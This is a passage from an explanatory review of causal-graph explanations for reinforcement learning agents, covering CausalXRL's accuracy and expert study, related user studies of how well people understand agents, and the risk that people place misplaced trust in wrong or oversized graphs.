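Zhang and colleagues say that their graphs approximate the agent's behavior and don't recover its internal reasoning. In MicroRTS, an arrow can reflect the rules of the game, the agent's habits, the opponent's habits or a mixture. The arrow from barracks to ranged units, for example, requires both a rule that barracks can produce ranged units and a policy that produces them.

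The causal reading holds only if the features include every common cause. To reduce confounding, the researchers also give the trees the time elapsed in the game, since many counts rise or fall together as a game progresses. But the trees don't receive the current count of the unit whose change they predict. This count could be a common cause, because a team with no heavy units can't lose any. Adding it to the inputs would be a simple improvement.

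The threshold also affects which arrows appear in the graph. When the researchers raised it from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared from an example graph. Two of these, from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units, represent production that the game's rules allow. Raising the threshold to 99% removed three more, including the pair that suggested a trade-off between blue heavy and ranged units. That trade-off is part of the paper's main example of a local graph.

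#### Predicting the agent's actions

To test fidelity, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's action to the graph and predicted it from its parents, giving more weight to parents with stronger arrows. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
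| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

CausalXRL was the most accurate in three of the four environments, but the graph may not be the reason. CausalXRL combines many trees, while the baseline uses only one, and the comparison doesn't include the same combination of trees without a graph. The test also covers only states in which the action has at least one parent in the graph. It doesn't directly validate the MicroRTS graphs that people saw, which show relationships between unit counts and have no node for the action.

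CausalXRL did build the MicroRTS-Lite graph faster, taking 0.5 seconds compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two standard methods based on conditional independence tests.

#### The expert study

Eight experienced strategy game players evaluated the explanations over video calls. They first watched a game, wrote down the causal relationships they noticed and compared them with the global graph. They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. They could not look at earlier moments in the game when they had the local graph, but when they did not have it, they could look back and also saw scores for how much each feature contributed to the agent's decision.

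The experts answered 8 of 8 questions correctly with the local graph and 4 of 8 without it. Each expert seems to have answered one question under each condition. If so, four did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graph made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight (2 × ½⁴). Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and too small for statistical comparisons.

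Average ratings on a five-point scale were mostly high:

| Statement | Global graph | Local graph |
|---|---|---|
| It helped me understand the agent | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| I was satisfied with it | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| It gave enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| I am confident the agent will act as explained | Not asked | 4.38 |
| I can anticipate the agent's next moves | Not asked | 4.00 |
| It is consistent with the agent's strategy | Not asked | 4.75 |

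One expert wanted the global graph to show the direction of each effect. The two negative arrows between heavy and ranged units also confused this expert at first, and the experimenter had to explain that they represented a trade-off. These comments are useful for improving the display, but the ratings are harder to interpret because the paper reports none for the condition without the graph.

### Whether people know when an explanation has helped

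High ratings would be more persuasive if people could tell when they had understood an agent. Towers, Du and colleagues tested this with 100 people and the game Ms. Pac-Man in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained agents to pursue four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants had to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

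None of the four types of explanation used a causal graph, but the results are relevant to how much ratings can be trusted. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average rating of how well the explanation helped participants understand the goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
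| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants rated the video and the description of the next action almost equally, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. When participants were "very confident" in an answer based on the description, they were right only 21% of the time. They did clearly better than guessing for every goal only when they had the video.

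Such tests are still uncommon. Towers and colleagues cite a review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) write in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that studies involving people often measure only their opinions. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that people may rate explanations highly for being persuasive.

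Comparing similar explanation methods can also fail to show a benefit. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared three ways of generating "even if" explanations, which describe changes that would not have altered the agent's action. Its user study found no significant difference between them.

Finding the cause of a failure is closer to what a developer needs than predicting the next action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to two groups and asked them why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. In each case, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Both groups saw a video and four snapshots, and one group also saw images of how the world would have had to look for the robot to choose the right action.

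To produce these images, the researchers trained a model to predict the previous state from an action and its result. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The images significantly improved people's understanding of the robot's policy. This suggests that simulating alternatives can help people diagnose failures even without a causal graph. Comparing a group given only the images with a group given the images and a graph would test whether the graph improves understanding further.

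### Misplaced trust and checkable arrows

A causal graph can look authoritative even when it is wrong or too large to read. The simulated driving task has 600 possible arrows, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of variables remain difficult to display. Errors are also common. In a robot task, causal dynamics learning misclassified about 54 of 552 possible arrows, and a person looking at that graph could not tell which ones were wrong.

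Studies of everyday decisions also give some reason for caution. *How causal information affects decisions* found that causal diagrams could make people's choices less accurate in areas they already knew about, although the diagrams sometimes helped people with less experience. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, participants judged diagrams by their existing beliefs, and some thought the diagrams were oversimplified. *Less is more* points out that most earlier research on causal reasoning used small, unfamiliar examples. A doctor or driver looking at an agent's graph, by contrast, would have strong beliefs about many of the variables.

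The main reply is that people can check explicit arrows one at a time, which they can't do with a neural network's weights. Someone who plays StarCraft II can see that an arrow from workers to money is missing, and someone who knows MicroRTS can notice a missing arrow from barracks to heavy units. This advantage is real, but it applies mainly to arrows that describe the environment. For example, a driver who knows how traffic works can't tell from that knowledge whether a car's policy relies on daylight.

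Each missing arrow in a graph of the policy is a prediction that a tester can check. If the graph has no arrow from brightness to the action, changing only the brightness should not change the action. If it does, the developer knows that the explanation is wrong and that the policy may need fixing.

Correcting the graph fixes the agent only if the agent uses the graph to make decisions. GRADER plans with its graph, so removing a false arrow and refitting the model can change its decisions. A developer can likewise correct a mask and retrain the policy. In CausalXRL, the graph is separate from the policy, so editing the graph changes only the explanation. Zhang and colleagues hope to let experts edit the graph and simulate how the policy would change.

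None of the three user studies of causal graphs gave people a deliberately false graph or an agent with a known shortcut, so they don't show how often people would notice either problem. A direct experiment could use two cars that behave identically on the training roads, one responding to traffic and the other to brightness. Participants would see an explanation of each car and predict which would fail on a dark, crowded road.
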